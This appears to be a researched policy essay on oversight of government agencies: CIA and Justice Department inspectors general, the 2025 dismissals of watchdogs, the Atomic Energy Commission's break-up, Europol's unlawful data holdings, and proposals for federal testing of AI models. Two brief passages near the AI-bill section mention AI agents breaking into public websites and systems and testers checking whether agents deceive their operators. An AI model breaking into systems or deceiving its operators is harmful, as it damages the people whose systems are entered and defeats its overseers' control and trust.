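David Buckley, the CIA's inspector general, published a summary of his findings in July 2014. He found that five CIA employees (two lawyers and three computer specialists) had improperly entered the committee's files or caused others to do so. The agency's security office had run a keyword search of all the majority staff's emails on the network and read some of them. Brennan had already ordered the CIA's review to stop, but the office did not know about his order. Buckley also found that the allegation that Senate staff had committed a crime rested on inaccurate information, and that the three computer specialists had lacked candour in interviews with his office. Brennan apologised to the committee's leaders. The Justice Department declined to open a criminal investigation.

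Brennan then appointed a five-member board to decide whether anyone deserved punishment. Evan Bayh, a former Democratic senator, chaired it, and three of the other members were CIA officers. The board recommended no discipline for any of the five in a report that the CIA released in January 2015. It concluded that they had acted reasonably in an unprecedented situation, because the CIA and the committee had never clearly agreed on who could look at what on a network that the CIA owned.

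The two findings are compatible, since a search can be improper even if the people who ran it had some excuse. The missing agreement created real ambiguity, and an employee trying to trace a leak of classified papers might have thought the search was part of the job. But the director whose agency was at fault chose the people who would judge it, and most of them worked for him. Buckley's office had done its job well, contradicting the director's public denial within a few months and publishing the result, but nobody lost a job or a security clearance over what it found.

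However, the CIA's inspector general did not discover the search. Brennan told the committee about it, and the fight became public because Feinstein could speak on the Senate floor and had staff who knew the network. A private citizen whose files the CIA had entered would have had neither advantage. Buckley left the agency at the end of January 2015, for reasons the CIA said were unrelated. The Senate did not confirm a successor until 2021.

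### Records the Justice Department withheld

An inspector general needs an agency's files to make findings. The 1978 act entitled inspectors general to see "all records", but in 2010 FBI lawyers began to argue that the act did not override other laws protecting grand-jury evidence, wiretap recordings and credit reports. Justice Department leaders usually gave permission in the end, but each request took time, and officials whose department was under review now decided what the inspector general could see.

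Similar disputes arose at other agencies, and 47 inspectors general signed a joint letter of complaint to Congress in August 2014. At a House hearing the next month, inspectors general from the agencies accused of withholding records described their difficulties, and every member present expressed concern, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Inspectors General* (2014).

In July 2015 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the rest of the executive branch treats as binding, largely supported the FBI. It concluded that the department could share the protected material for many, but not all, of the inspector general's reviews. A serious argument supported this position. Secrecy protects people who appear in grand-jury evidence but are never charged, and the laws listed who could receive the material without mentioning inspectors general. The office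 reasoned that Congress should write an exception if it wanted one.

In December 2016, Congress passed the Inspector General Empowerment Act, which gave inspectors general access to all of their agencies' records unless a law names inspectors general and expressly limits their access. It also exempted them from the usual privacy-law restrictions on comparing data across agencies' computer systems. Three years later, the Justice Department's inspector general drew on many documents about the wiretap of Carter Page for his report on the applications to authorize it. His office might have obtained much of that material under the old rules, but only with permission from the department it was investigating.

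The act settled what the law says but gave inspectors general no new means of enforcing it. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security has since told Congress that the department "systematically obstructed" the office's work. According to Public Citizen, a consumer-advocacy group that criticises the Trump administration's treatment of these offices, the department had refused or withdrawn access to at least eight databases, in one case impeding a criminal investigation. The inspector general's available remedy was to write to the committees, much as the 47 had done before the act.

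### The dismissals of January 2025

Days into his second term, Trump removed 18 inspectors general by the Congressional Research Service's count, or 17 by other accounts, without notifying Congress in advance. They included the Defense Department's inspector general. Trump told reporters he didn't know them but that "some people thought that some were unfair" or were not doing their jobs.

Before Trump, Ronald Reagan dismissed all the serving inspectors general when he took office in 1981, and later rehired some. Congress tightened the law in 2022, after removals under Barack Obama and during Trump's first term, to require presidents to explain each removal properly. President Biden removed one inspector general under the new rules in 2024, but Trump ignored those rules when he made his later dismissals.

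Several of the dismissed officials sued. In September 2025 a federal judge agreed that the removals were unlawful but did not order the government to reinstate anyone, because Trump could lawfully dismiss them again after giving 30 days' notice. The notice rule gives Congress a month to object. Because there is no penalty for breaking it, the rule works only if the president chooses to follow it or Congress puts pressure on him when he does not.

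In January 2025 Trump also dismissed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose 2014 report had found the phone-records programme unlawful. That left one active member, the Republican Beth Williams, according to Just Security's *"Fired" Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board*. Without a quorum of three, the board cannot open new inquiries or issue reports in its own name.

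Two of the three, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Judge Reggie Walton, who had restricted the NSA's access to phone records in 2009, ruled in May 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful and ordered the government to restore both men. The statute doesn't specify when a president may remove members, but Walton inferred that they had protection from removal because the board was designed as a nonpartisan body of experts (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025). Without that protection, he wrote, the board would be "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (quoted in The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*).

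An appeals court suspended his order on 1 July. The D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) sets out the reasoning. Congress must use very clear language to limit a president's power to remove senior officials, and the board's statute contained none. The Supreme Court has occasionally read such a limit into a law that lacked one, but only for bodies that decide cases like a court, whereas the privacy board analyses and advises. LeBlanc and Felten objected that the board could not work without them. The judges replied that the Supreme Court had recently declined to keep dismissed officials in office despite similar arguments.

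The order did not discuss some evidence on the other side. The 2004 law that created the board said its members served at the president's pleasure, and Congress dropped that phrase when it rewrote the law in 2007. The Justice Department argued that Congress would not have limited removal so indirectly, according to MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025). The appeals court then paused the case until the Supreme Court ruled on a larger question.

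### May a president dismiss his own watchdogs?

The Supreme Court answered much of that question on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. By six votes to three, it held that Congress could not stop a president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission without good cause. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent on which dozens of independent agencies had relied. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the majority began with the Constitution's grant of "the executive power" to a single president. In the Court's view, if all such power belongs to the president, anyone who uses part of it must answer to him, so he must be able to dismiss them.

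The case for this view is partly democratic. Voters cannot remove the head of an agency, but they can vote out the president who appoints one. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote that removal keeps officials "accountable to the President, and the President to the people". The argument has some force for inspectors general too, because they can be lazy, biased or incompetent, and a rule that allowed dismissal only for proven misconduct could keep a bad one in office for years. Anyone who worries about unelected intelligence officials also has reason to worry about unelected auditors who cannot be removed.

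Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, pointed out that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. She asked why the Federal Reserve should be different, since the Court had upheld its governors' protection from removal on the same day, citing the Fed's "distinct historical tradition". A further objection applies to inspectors general. The threat of dismissal makes officials answer to the president, but part of an inspector general's job is to tell Congress and the public when the president's administration has broken the law, and voters cannot punish an abuse if nobody was free to report it.

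*Slaughter* changed little for most inspectors general, because almost none of them were protected from removal without good cause. A president could already remove those he appointed, for any reason, after giving notice. The ruling matters more for proposals to add that protection. Garvey (2021), in *Congress’s Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General*, thought it uncertain whether Congress could do so. It is still uncertain, but less likely since the ruling. A notice rule looks easier to defend, since it only delays a dismissal.

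The privacy board might still fall outside the ruling. The Court said that an agency uses executive power when it enforces a law against private parties, for instance by regulating or suing them, and the board does neither. That would help LeBlanc and Felten only if the judges also found that Congress had meant to protect them, which the appeals court doubted in 2025. Their case was still undecided in November 2026. Writing for the Brennan Center, James (2026) argued in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* that the outcome could affect other agencies as well.

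Lower courts are also deciding how far down the ranks the argument applies. In October 2026 Judge Jesse Furman refused to apply it to ordinary civil servants, writing that doing so would "unsettle the very equilibrium" of the constitutional system, as Wagner (2026) reported in *Judge*. His ruling matters to inspectors general because career staff do most of their work. An office whose head can be dismissed at will may still produce honest audits if its auditors are protected from such dismissal.

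Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, raised the problem that Congress may have given some agencies broad powers only because it expected them to be independent of the president. Once that independence is gone, the agencies still have the powers, and Congress would probably need enough votes to override a veto to take them back. The same risk arises if a legislature lets an intelligence agency test AI models on condition that an independent board reviews the work, because a few dismissals can end the independent review while the agency keeps its access.

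Roberts left one alternative open. Congress may create independent bodies to help with its own functions, as it did with the Government Accountability Office. The president would not control these auditors, but they would have to request files from agencies as outsiders, and even inspectors general, who work within the agencies, have had trouble getting them.

### What a quiet record means after 2025

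By August 2026 many inspector-general posts had been vacant for long periods, partly because of the pace of nominations and confirmations, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some offices reportedly had political appointees in management jobs below the inspector general, a marked break with past practice. At least some offices had also had their budgets and staff cut. An early analysis by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit, found that some offices issued far fewer reports in the six months to March 2026 than their historical average.

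In autumn 2025 the White House budget office withheld funding from the inspectors general's joint council for more than a month. The shared website for inspectors' reports went offline, along with some pages where the public could report fraud and abuse. Some House Republicans later proposed abolishing the council. By then its members had elected as their leader Cheryl Mason, whom Trump had appointed inspector general for veterans' affairs. *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0*, an essay in Executive Functions, a newsletter on presidential power, says it is "largely, but not entirely" correct that Trump has brought the inspectors general under his control, and assigns much of the responsibility to Congress.

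The inspector general offices are still working. In October 2025, the Justice Department's inspector general published a critical history of the FBI's database searches, and the Homeland Security inspector general's complaint shows that a sitting inspector general can still object in writing. The decline also varies by agency, so it would be wrong to discount every agency equally.

Inspectors general made most of their known findings about US security agencies under a system with more staff, fewer vacancies and less reason to fear dismissal. Those findings remain good evidence of what the agencies did at the time, but they are hard to compare with later ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing staff and database access cut an inspector general's detection rate from 50% to 15%. If an agency still committed 20 serious violations a year, the published count would fall from ten to three.

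This weakens one of the better arguments for giving new powers to an agency with a bad record, which is that outsiders already watch it closely. By the earlier calculation, that argument holds only if those outsiders catch at least about half of the agency's abuses. Nobody has measured whether inspectors general caught that many before 2025, and there is less reason to assume they do now.

Some evidence of scrutiny is public even when its results are secret: whether an agency has a confirmed inspector general, how many auditors the office employs, how many reports it issues and whether it has complained about access. By law, the inspectors general for the CIA and for the intelligence agencies as a whole must also certify regularly whether they have had full and direct access to the information they need. A similar statement about access to the test files from the NSA's work on AI models would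 be more informative than another year without a reported violation.

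## The Atomic Energy Commission and its break-up in 1974

Congress responded to misconduct at the NSA and the FBI mostly by adding courts, committees and inspectors. It went further with the Atomic Energy Commission, which made nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power and regulated reactor safety. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and divided its work between two new agencies. The commission's history is relevant to AI because senators have proposed that the Energy Department, which inherited the commission's weapons laboratories, should evaluate advanced models.

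### Civilian control

In 1945 the US Army controlled nearly all American work on atomic energy through the Manhattan Project, which had built the first bombs. That October the War Department backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have let serving officers run a new atomic agency and heavily penalized breaches of secrecy. Many of the project's scientists lobbied against it. Senator Brien McMahon offered a rival bill for civilian control, and Congress passed an amended version in the summer of 1946.

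The new law put five civilian commissioners in charge and gave the armed forces a liaison committee to advise on military work. It also created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with members from both houses of Congress, to supervise the commission. The civilians had won control, but the commission's main task was still to make bombs. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the act stressed secrecy and weapons production, mentioned peaceful uses only in passing and gave the government a virtual monopoly of the technology. Outsiders still had little chance of learning what the commission was doing.

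### Promoter and regulator

By 1954 American officials feared that the Soviet Union or Britain would be first to develop nuclear power. A new Atomic Energy Act opened the technology to private companies and required the commission both to encourage them and to write rules protecting the public from radiation. Walker and Wellock, who were both official historians at the agency that succeeded the commission as regulator, judge that these duties and the weapons programme "proved to be incompatible" in a single agency.

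The conflict surfaced within two years. In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, then a novel design, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The commission's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported internally that too little was known to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the application was still under review, the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, let slip to Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking.

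A dissenting commissioner, Thomas Murray, revealed the experts' doubts to Congress. The Joint Committee asked for their report, but the commission would share it only if the committee kept it confidential. The commission refused to give Michigan's governor a copy. In August it approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the company resolve the safety questions before operating the reactor. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the commission would not ordinarily issue a permit on this basis, but said that waiting might delay "a very important program". The reactor suffered a partial meltdown in 1966, although almost no radiation escaped.

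After this dispute, the Joint Committee's staff considered splitting the commission but advised against it because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. Congress instead required the commission to publish the experts' reports on licence applications and to hold public hearings on every reactor.

### Fallout and experiments

The commission began testing bombs in Nevada in 1951 and exploded about 100 above ground over the next eleven years. It avoided testing when the wind blew towards Las Vegas or Los Angeles, so much of the fallout landed on small towns and ranches in Nevada and Utah. In a 1957 booklet, it advised residents not to worry. Yet Walker and Wellock explain that in 1946 specialists in radiation protection had stopped treating any dose as certifiably safe. The commission warned film manufacturers where fallout might ruin their products, but gave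 dairy farmers no similar warning, although radioactive iodine reaches children through milk. Later estimates of the extra thyroid cancers the tests caused nationwide range from about 11,000 to 212,000.

In 1953 more than 4,000 sheep died near the test site. The commission blamed causes such as malnutrition, and the ranchers lost their lawsuit. In 1982 the judge who had ruled against them found that the government had deceived his court, but an appeals court overturned that ruling. Whether the commission committed fraud in that case is therefore uncertain. Its reassurances to residents are a clearer failing, because it had reason to know they went beyond the evidence.

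The commission also paid for experiments on people. President Clinton appointed an advisory committee to examine this research after Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary disclosed details in 1993. According to the Los Angeles Times (1995), the experiments ran from 1944 to 1974, and many of the subjects were Black, poor, imprisoned or gravely ill. Researchers fed boys at a Massachusetts state school oatmeal containing radioactive tracers, and irradiated the testicles of prisoners in Oregon and Washington. Researchers under the Army had begun injecting hospital patients with plutonium before the commission existed, but the commission kept those injections secret.

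The commission sometimes kept information secret for non-military reasons. In 1947 one official wrote that documents about human experiments should stay secret if they might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. The commission's general manager set out rules on patients' consent that year, but the advisory committee found little evidence that researchers had received them. *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (American Institute of Physics, 1995) quotes the committee's judgment that radiation had probably done less damage than "the initial secrecy, however well motivated" and the later failures to be honest about it.

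### Doubts from inside

In 1969 two scientists at the commission's Livermore laboratory, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, attacked its limits on public exposure to radiation. They calculated that if everyone in the country received the permitted average dose, there would be 17,000 more cancers a year, a figure they later raised to 32,000. The commission replied that they had extrapolated from high doses and that the whole population could not receive the doses permitted at the edge of a nuclear plant. Most radiation specialists agreed with the commission.

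In 1971 the commission nevertheless proposed design targets that would cut permitted releases about a hundredfold. The targets demanded less of the industry than that figure suggests, because in 1968 most plants had already released less than 3% of the permitted amount in liquids and less than 1% in gases. Gofman and Tamplin accused the commission of retaliating against them. Tamplin lost most of his staff, and Gofman lost funding for his research and left the laboratory in 1973. Even if their numbers were too high, such treatment would discourage colleagues with more accurate numbers from speaking up.

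The commission handled doubts about emergency cooling worse, because those doubts came from its own tests. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so a plant that loses its cooling water needs an emergency supply to stop the fuel from melting. Engineers had assumed that the containment building would hold in the radioactivity if this supply failed. By 1967 a task force had concluded that the building might not do so in the larger new plants, so public safety depended much more on the emergency system.

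The commission had little evidence that the emergency cooling system would work. Walker and Wellock write that it moved money from safety research on existing designs to breeder reactors. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho drained the water through a break in a small, electrically heated model and pumped in emergency coolant. About 90% of the coolant flowed out through the same break and never reached the core, which the researchers had not predicted. The model was only nine inches long, compared with 144 inches for a real core, and differed from a power reactor in other ways, so the result did not prove that the plants were unsafe.

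The commission tried to keep the tests secret, even from the Joint Committee, while it wrote interim rules. When the news came out, critics demanded that it close the eleven plants then running. Public hearings began in 1972, took 135 days, and exposed disagreements among the commission's experts. Alvin Weinberg, who ran its Oak Ridge laboratory and had promoted nuclear power since 1945, was among those pressing the commission on safety. By Weinberg's account, Chet Holifield, a leader of the Joint Committee, told him that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time to leave nuclear energy. Weinberg lost his post in 1973.

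### What Congress could see

The Joint Committee was well placed to scrutinise the commission. It had access to secrets, and the law required the commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". It was also willing to quarrel with the commission, as the breeder dispute showed, but most of the quarrels were about how to build reactors faster. In 1956 Holifield and Senator Albert Gore proposed making the commission build six pilot plants itself, and in 1971 the committee was pressing the commission to speed up licensing. Members who wanted more reactors sooner had little reason to look for safety problems that would cause delay.

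Complaints were also a poor substitute for such scrutiny, because secrecy kept people living near the test site from seeing the data they needed to challenge the commission. Reactor licensing was more open because of the 1957 reforms, and the cooling tests became public within months. The experiments on people took decades to cause a scandal, even though researchers had described many of them in scientific journals. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *ACHRE Report* cites a 1986 House subcommittee report on them, seven years before O'Leary's disclosures. Congress had broken up the commission in 1974, mainly over reactor safety and energy policy, when much of its worst conduct was still hidden.

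### The split

New leaders tried to reform the commission before Congress abolished it. James Schlesinger, who became chairman in 1971, told the nuclear industry not to expect the agency to fight its political battles. He also accepted a court ruling that the commission had made a "mockery" of environmental law. These changes won over some critics, but the disputes about cooling and radioactive waste continued. The regulatory staff was also overstretched. Between 1965 and 1970 it grew by about 50% while its caseload grew by about 600%, so each person had more than four times as much work.

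President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act, which replaced the Atomic Energy Commission with two agencies, on 11 October 1974. According to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), the new agencies opened on 19 January 1975. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the regulation of civilian nuclear power. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and weapons work, and became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. Safety was only one reason for the change, as Congress also wanted to bring scattered energy research together.

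In a blog post, the NRC (2014) credited the split with "ensuring credible oversight of the nuclear industry". The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 was the first serious test of that claim. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but little radiation escaped.

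President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. One of the NRC's own commissioners thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found it so preoccupied with licensing that it neglected overall safety. Among the failings were these:

- The NRC classed problems affecting several plants as "generic", which let it license a plant without solving them. In 1976 its outside safety experts asked for more study of possible accidents at Three Mile Island. Staff called the matter generic, and the plant got its licence two years later.
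- After operators at an Ohio plant shut off emergency cooling during a 1977 incident, an NRC inspector tried for five months to get colleagues to act. He finally reached two commissioners a week before the accident in Pennsylvania.
- The main inspector for Three Mile Island had finished an inspection shortly before the accident by reading records and interviewing staff, without physically examining any equipment.

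Kemeny's commission concluded that the NRC could not assure acceptable safety with "its present organization, staff, and attitudes".

Much of this was familiar because the regulatory staff had moved into the NRC largely intact and brought its working methods with it. The old commission had also approved construction at Three Mile Island. Like the commission in 1956, the NRC let companies build first and resolve safety questions later. By the time of the full safety review, a company had spent or committed hundreds of millions of dollars, which made it hard for the NRC to order major changes. Congress had removed the duty to promote nuclear power but kept a licensing process that gave regulators a strong reason not to stop a half-built plant.

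The accident does not show that the split was useless, because four years is a short time to change an agency's habits and nobody knows how the old commission would have performed. Unlike the old commission, the NRC also had no weapons programme to protect. But separation alone did little to change the inspectors' methods or their managers' attitudes. It did even less for the weapons sites, where the Energy Department still both ran production and supervised safety. In 1989 the FBI raided one of them, Rocky Flats in Colorado, over environmental crimes, and the company operating it later pleaded guilty.

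### The Energy Department and AI

The case for giving the department a role in AI rests on its laboratories. The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act*, a now-defunct bill from 2024, cited more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers at 17 sites, as well as classified computers for maintaining nuclear weapons. The bill would have given the department $2.4 billion a year for five years both to develop AI and to evaluate its risks, according to AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act*, an entry in a database of AI laws. Giving one agency both jobs would have repeated the conflict of 1954, though the department would not have had the power to license.

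In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a stronger role for the Energy Department. Their bill would require developers to submit advanced systems to a testing programme in the department and bar them from deploying a system until it met safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). *S. 2938*, a page on the bill tracker LegisLetter, lists fines of at least $1 million a day. Hawley has also won compensation for Missourians exposed to waste from the bomb programme, so he presumably knows that the department descends from the Atomic Energy Commission.

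The commission's abuses are weak evidence about the department's present staff, because the people responsible left long ago. A current conflict of interest is a better reason for caution. In November 2025 President Trump put the department in charge of the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI, and leading AI companies have since joined as partners. If the department also decided which of these companies' models could be sold, a model's failure in testing might delay the department's own projects.

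The Hawley-Blumenthal bill was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee and has not advanced since. In September 2026, after AI agents broke into public websites and systems, the sponsors pressed congressional leaders for a vote. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that the House speaker planned no action on AI before the elections. The bill will expire in early January unless Congress passes it first.

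Other senators have considered giving oversight to the Commerce Department. A Senate aide and a lobbyist told Reuters, in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), about talks on letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed that the department's National Institute of Standards and Technology set safety standards, with government and independent groups testing models against them. A committee aide told Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) that tests involving nuclear or biological weapons might need national-security expertise, while outside testers might be able to check whether AI agents deceive their operators. That would leave room for the Energy Department's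 laboratories without giving them the final decision. But the Commerce Department also promotes American business, so moving the power there would not remove the conflict that led to the Atomic Energy Commission's break-up.

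## Europol's unlawful data holdings and the law that allowed them

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission after losing confidence in it, but the European Union passed a law that gave its police agency, Europol, ways to keep personal data it was holding unlawfully. The EU's data-protection watchdog had ordered Europol to delete the data less than six months earlier, in January 2022. The watchdog sued over the new law, and in November 2026 it lost its final appeal without any court having decided whether the law was valid.

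### What Europol kept

Europol cannot run its own investigations. It gathers information from national police forces, looks for links between cases in different countries and sends back what it finds. A 2016 regulation allowed it to process data only on certain categories of people, such as suspects, convicted criminals, victims, witnesses and suspects' contacts, so Europol had to work out which category each person in its files belonged to. These limits were generally stricter than those on national police, as the European Data Protection Supervisor told the parliamentarians who scrutinise Europol (EDPS, 2020). A national force could therefore lawfully hold a set of data that Europol could not lawfully store.

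The categories suited a file on a named gang. But police forces were no longer collecting only targeted information, according to the supervisor's finding quoted in Statewatch's *Europol unlawfully processing personal data of vast numbers of innocent people*. They were sending Europol datasets too large for it to sort properly. A seized phone, for example, may contain messages from the suspect's dentist and photographs of other people's children. Europol kept some of these datasets for years without establishing who was in them.

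*The Guardian* put the total at 4 petabytes (4 million gigabytes) or more, according to The Shift News' *EU data protection watchdog orders Europol to delete massive cache* (2022). The data came from crime reports, hacked encrypted phone services and asylum seekers who had never been involved in a crime. They covered at least a quarter of a million current or former suspects in terrorism and serious crime, as well as those suspects' contacts. Nobody knows how many people in the files had no link to crime, because Europol had not done the sorting needed to count them.

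### The admonishment and the order

The supervisor is an independent authority that checks whether EU bodies obey data-protection law. In April 2019 it opened an inquiry, on its own initiative, into how Europol analysed large datasets. It could not rely on complaints, because the people in the files did not know Europol had their data.

On 17 September 2020 the supervisor admonished Europol for breaking the principle of data minimisation, which forbids holding more personal data than a task requires. It had never admonished an EU body before. Europol had two months to produce a plan and six to act on it, according to eucrim, a journal of European criminal law. The supervisor called the problem "structural", meaning it came from Europol's ordinary working methods and from the data that member states chose to send.

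Europol made some changes but did not set a suitable time limit for sorting the data. On 3 January 2022 the EDPS (2022) therefore ordered it to delete data on people with "no established link to a criminal activity". The order gave Europol six months to sort each new dataset, after which it had to erase anything still unsorted, and a year to comply for the datasets it already held.

The original breach seems to have come more from a mismatch between the rules and Europol's work than from deliberate abuse. The fifteen months after the admonishment are harder to excuse, because Europol continued the practice knowing that its independent supervisor considered it unlawful.

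### Was the old rule workable?

Europol said the order would damage its "ability to analyse complex and large datasets" for national police forces, according to IAPP's *Europol says EDPS order limiting data collection practices jeopardizes investigations* (2022). Ylva Johansson, the EU commissioner for home affairs, called the potential risk "huge". Member states also considered the data crucial.

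They had a point, because when police copy a criminal network's server, they often cannot tell a courier from a customer or a bystander until they have analysed the messages. A rule that requires them to categorise people first is close to impossible to follow. Six months may also be too short to analyse a large encrypted dataset in several languages, and a name that means nothing in one country's files may belong to a suspect in another's. Small police forces without their own analysts would lose the most if Europol had to turn such data away.

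The supervisor was concerned about people in the dataset who had no connection to crime. Such a person may appear in a police search years later because a suspect once had their number. A mistaken link becomes more likely the longer Europol keeps the data and the more countries can draw on its analysis. In its answers to questions about the order, the EDPS (2022) said the aim was to ensure that Europol did not process these people's data for longer than necessary. The order still allowed Europol to analyse large datasets as long as it sorted them in time.

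These arguments support a longer time limit better than they support having none. Reasonable legislators could disagree with a regulator about whether the limit should be six months or eighteen, and the treaties give that choice to legislators.

### The amended regulation

The European Commission proposed a wider mandate for Europol in December 2020, three months after the admonishment and more than a year before the deletion order, so the order cannot have prompted the whole reform. But the clauses on data that Europol already held were a response to the dispute. According to Agence Europe's *Retroactive data processing*, the French government, which was chairing the Council of member states' ministers in early 2022, took steps towards a legal solution.

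The amended regulation took effect on 28 June 2022. It gave Europol up to 18 months to sort a new dataset, or three years in justified cases. It also allowed Europol to process unsorted data for as long as it supported a specific criminal investigation that needed the data.

eucrim's *Spotlight EDPS Action for Annulment against Parts of New Europol Regulation* explains that two transitional clauses, Articles 74a and 74b, let member states retroactively authorise Europol to process large datasets they had sent before the new law. The supervisor's order still formally existed, but the law changed about six months before Europol's January 2023 deadline for complying with it on old data.

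In return, the legislators required Europol, among other things, to appoint a fundamental rights officer. A member state that wanted Europol to keep using old data for an investigation had to confirm that its own law permitted this. Nobody at Europol faced a penalty for the earlier breach.

### The supervisor in court

On 16 September 2022 the supervisor asked the EU's courts to annul the two clauses. It argued that the clauses left individuals unsure of their rights and threatened its own independence by "legalising retroactively" a practice it had found unlawful. An authority cannot enforce rules effectively if the body it has just ruled against can have them rewritten before the compliance deadline.

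In September 2023 the EU's General Court dismissed the action without ruling on that argument, because the clauses did not directly affect the supervisor's legal situation, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The action brought by the European Data Protection Supervisor* (2023). Member states, the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission may challenge any EU law, but most others must first show that the law directly concerns them.

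The supervisor appealed. Riehle recounts in *AG* that it relied on a 1990 judgment in which the Court of Justice let the European Parliament bring a case to protect its own powers, although the treaty did not then give Parliament that right. In May 2025 the court's Advocate General, who gives judges an independent opinion before they rule, sided with the supervisor on this point. He advised the court to set aside the dismissal, according to MLex's *EU data watchdog's appeal on its powers should be admissible* (2025).

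The Court of Justice disagreed on 17 November 2026. Baldari (2026) reported in *La Corte di giustizia contro il Garante europeo dei dati* that the Court considers the supervisor's mandate limited because it is not a constitutional body. The judges held that the supervisor had not lost any formal powers, according to Alexandersson (2026) in a post on a Swedish digital-rights site titled *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös* ("EU judgment makes the EU's data protection authority meaningless"). They did not decide whether the clauses were valid or whether Europol's continued use of the data respected fundamental rights.

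There is a good reason to limit such lawsuits, because an unelected regulator that could sue whenever lawmakers relaxed the rules it enforces could delay ordinary democratic decisions for years. This case took four. But the judgment leaves a gap, because the institutions with an automatic right to challenge the clauses are the ones that wrote them, plus member states, many of which wanted them. An individual could in principle challenge Europol's use of their data and argue that the law behind it is invalid, but they would first have to find out that Europol had their data.

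### Training algorithms on police data

Europol's interest in large datasets goes beyond individual investigations. Computing's *Europol ordered to delete data concerning individuals with no criminal link* reported that the agency appeared to be using them to develop new tools and train algorithms. That cautious wording does not establish which models Europol trained or on whose data.

One stated purpose of the 2022 amendment to Europol's regulation was to give the agency a role in research and innovation, as the title of the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) shows. The amended regulation lets Europol use personal data to train and test algorithms. Europol must keep each project's data in a separate environment, inform the supervisor beforehand and delete the data afterwards.

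Machine learning makes the dispute over unsorted data harder to resolve. A program trained to pick out criminal messages also needs examples of innocent ones, so an agency that trains such programs has a reason to want data on people with no link to crime. Deleting the data after training removes the original messages, but the model retains information from them and may sometimes reproduce details. An order to delete data within a year therefore protects people much less if the agency can train a model first. Early access to AI models carries a similar risk, since an agency that deletes a model can still keep a record of the software flaws the model helped it find.

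### The 2026 proposal

On 24 June 2026 the Commission proposed another new legal framework for Europol. The plan would double its staff, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU moves to turn Europol into an operational police force*. Bellaert (2026), in *With greater power comes no extra accountability*, a legal analysis from Ghent University, thinks a European FBI is still far off, but identifies several large extensions of Europol's access to data:

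- Europol's direct exchanges of personal data with private companies, which the 2022 law allowed for terrorism, extremism and online child sexual abuse, would extend to every type of crime it deals with.
- Member states would have to supply its cross-checking service with "any data that relates to forms of crime" within its remit. The general duty covers only "necessary" information, so the proposal leaves it unclear how much they must send.
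- A new Europol cloud would connect to national police systems, although the proposal does not explain how.

Bellaert argues that the Commission did not fix the weaknesses in Europol's accountability. Statewatch's *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026) describes the access to personal data as unprecedented and as part of a wider plan for more AI in policing. The centre-right EPP, the largest group in the European Parliament, supports a stronger Europol to fight organised crime and terrorism.

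Complaints about Europol's current conduct have continued alongside the proposal. Computer Weekly's *Complaint urges ban on ‘unlawful’ Europol processing of personal data* (2026) reports that in July, after a press investigation, the migration campaign group Front-Lex asked the supervisor to ban Europol's unlawful data processing. In November, Oren's *Europol Faces Renewed Scrutiny Over Data Protection Failures* (2026) reported that the supervisor had opened a new investigation into how the agency handles sensitive information. If that is right, legislators are again considering wider powers before they know whether Europol has obeyed the current limits.

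### Correcting a rule or rewarding a breach

A legislature has to be able to change a bad rule even after an agency has broken it. So when a legislature changes a law after a violation, as Congress also did with US surveillance law, the timing does little to show whether the change was justified.

A new law's effect on future conduct is worth separating from its effect on past conduct. If six months was too short to sort a large dataset, the remedy was a longer limit for data that arrived after the change. That part of the 2022 regulation would have made sense even if Europol had never broken a rule, but the clauses on old data made sense only because Europol had broken the rules.

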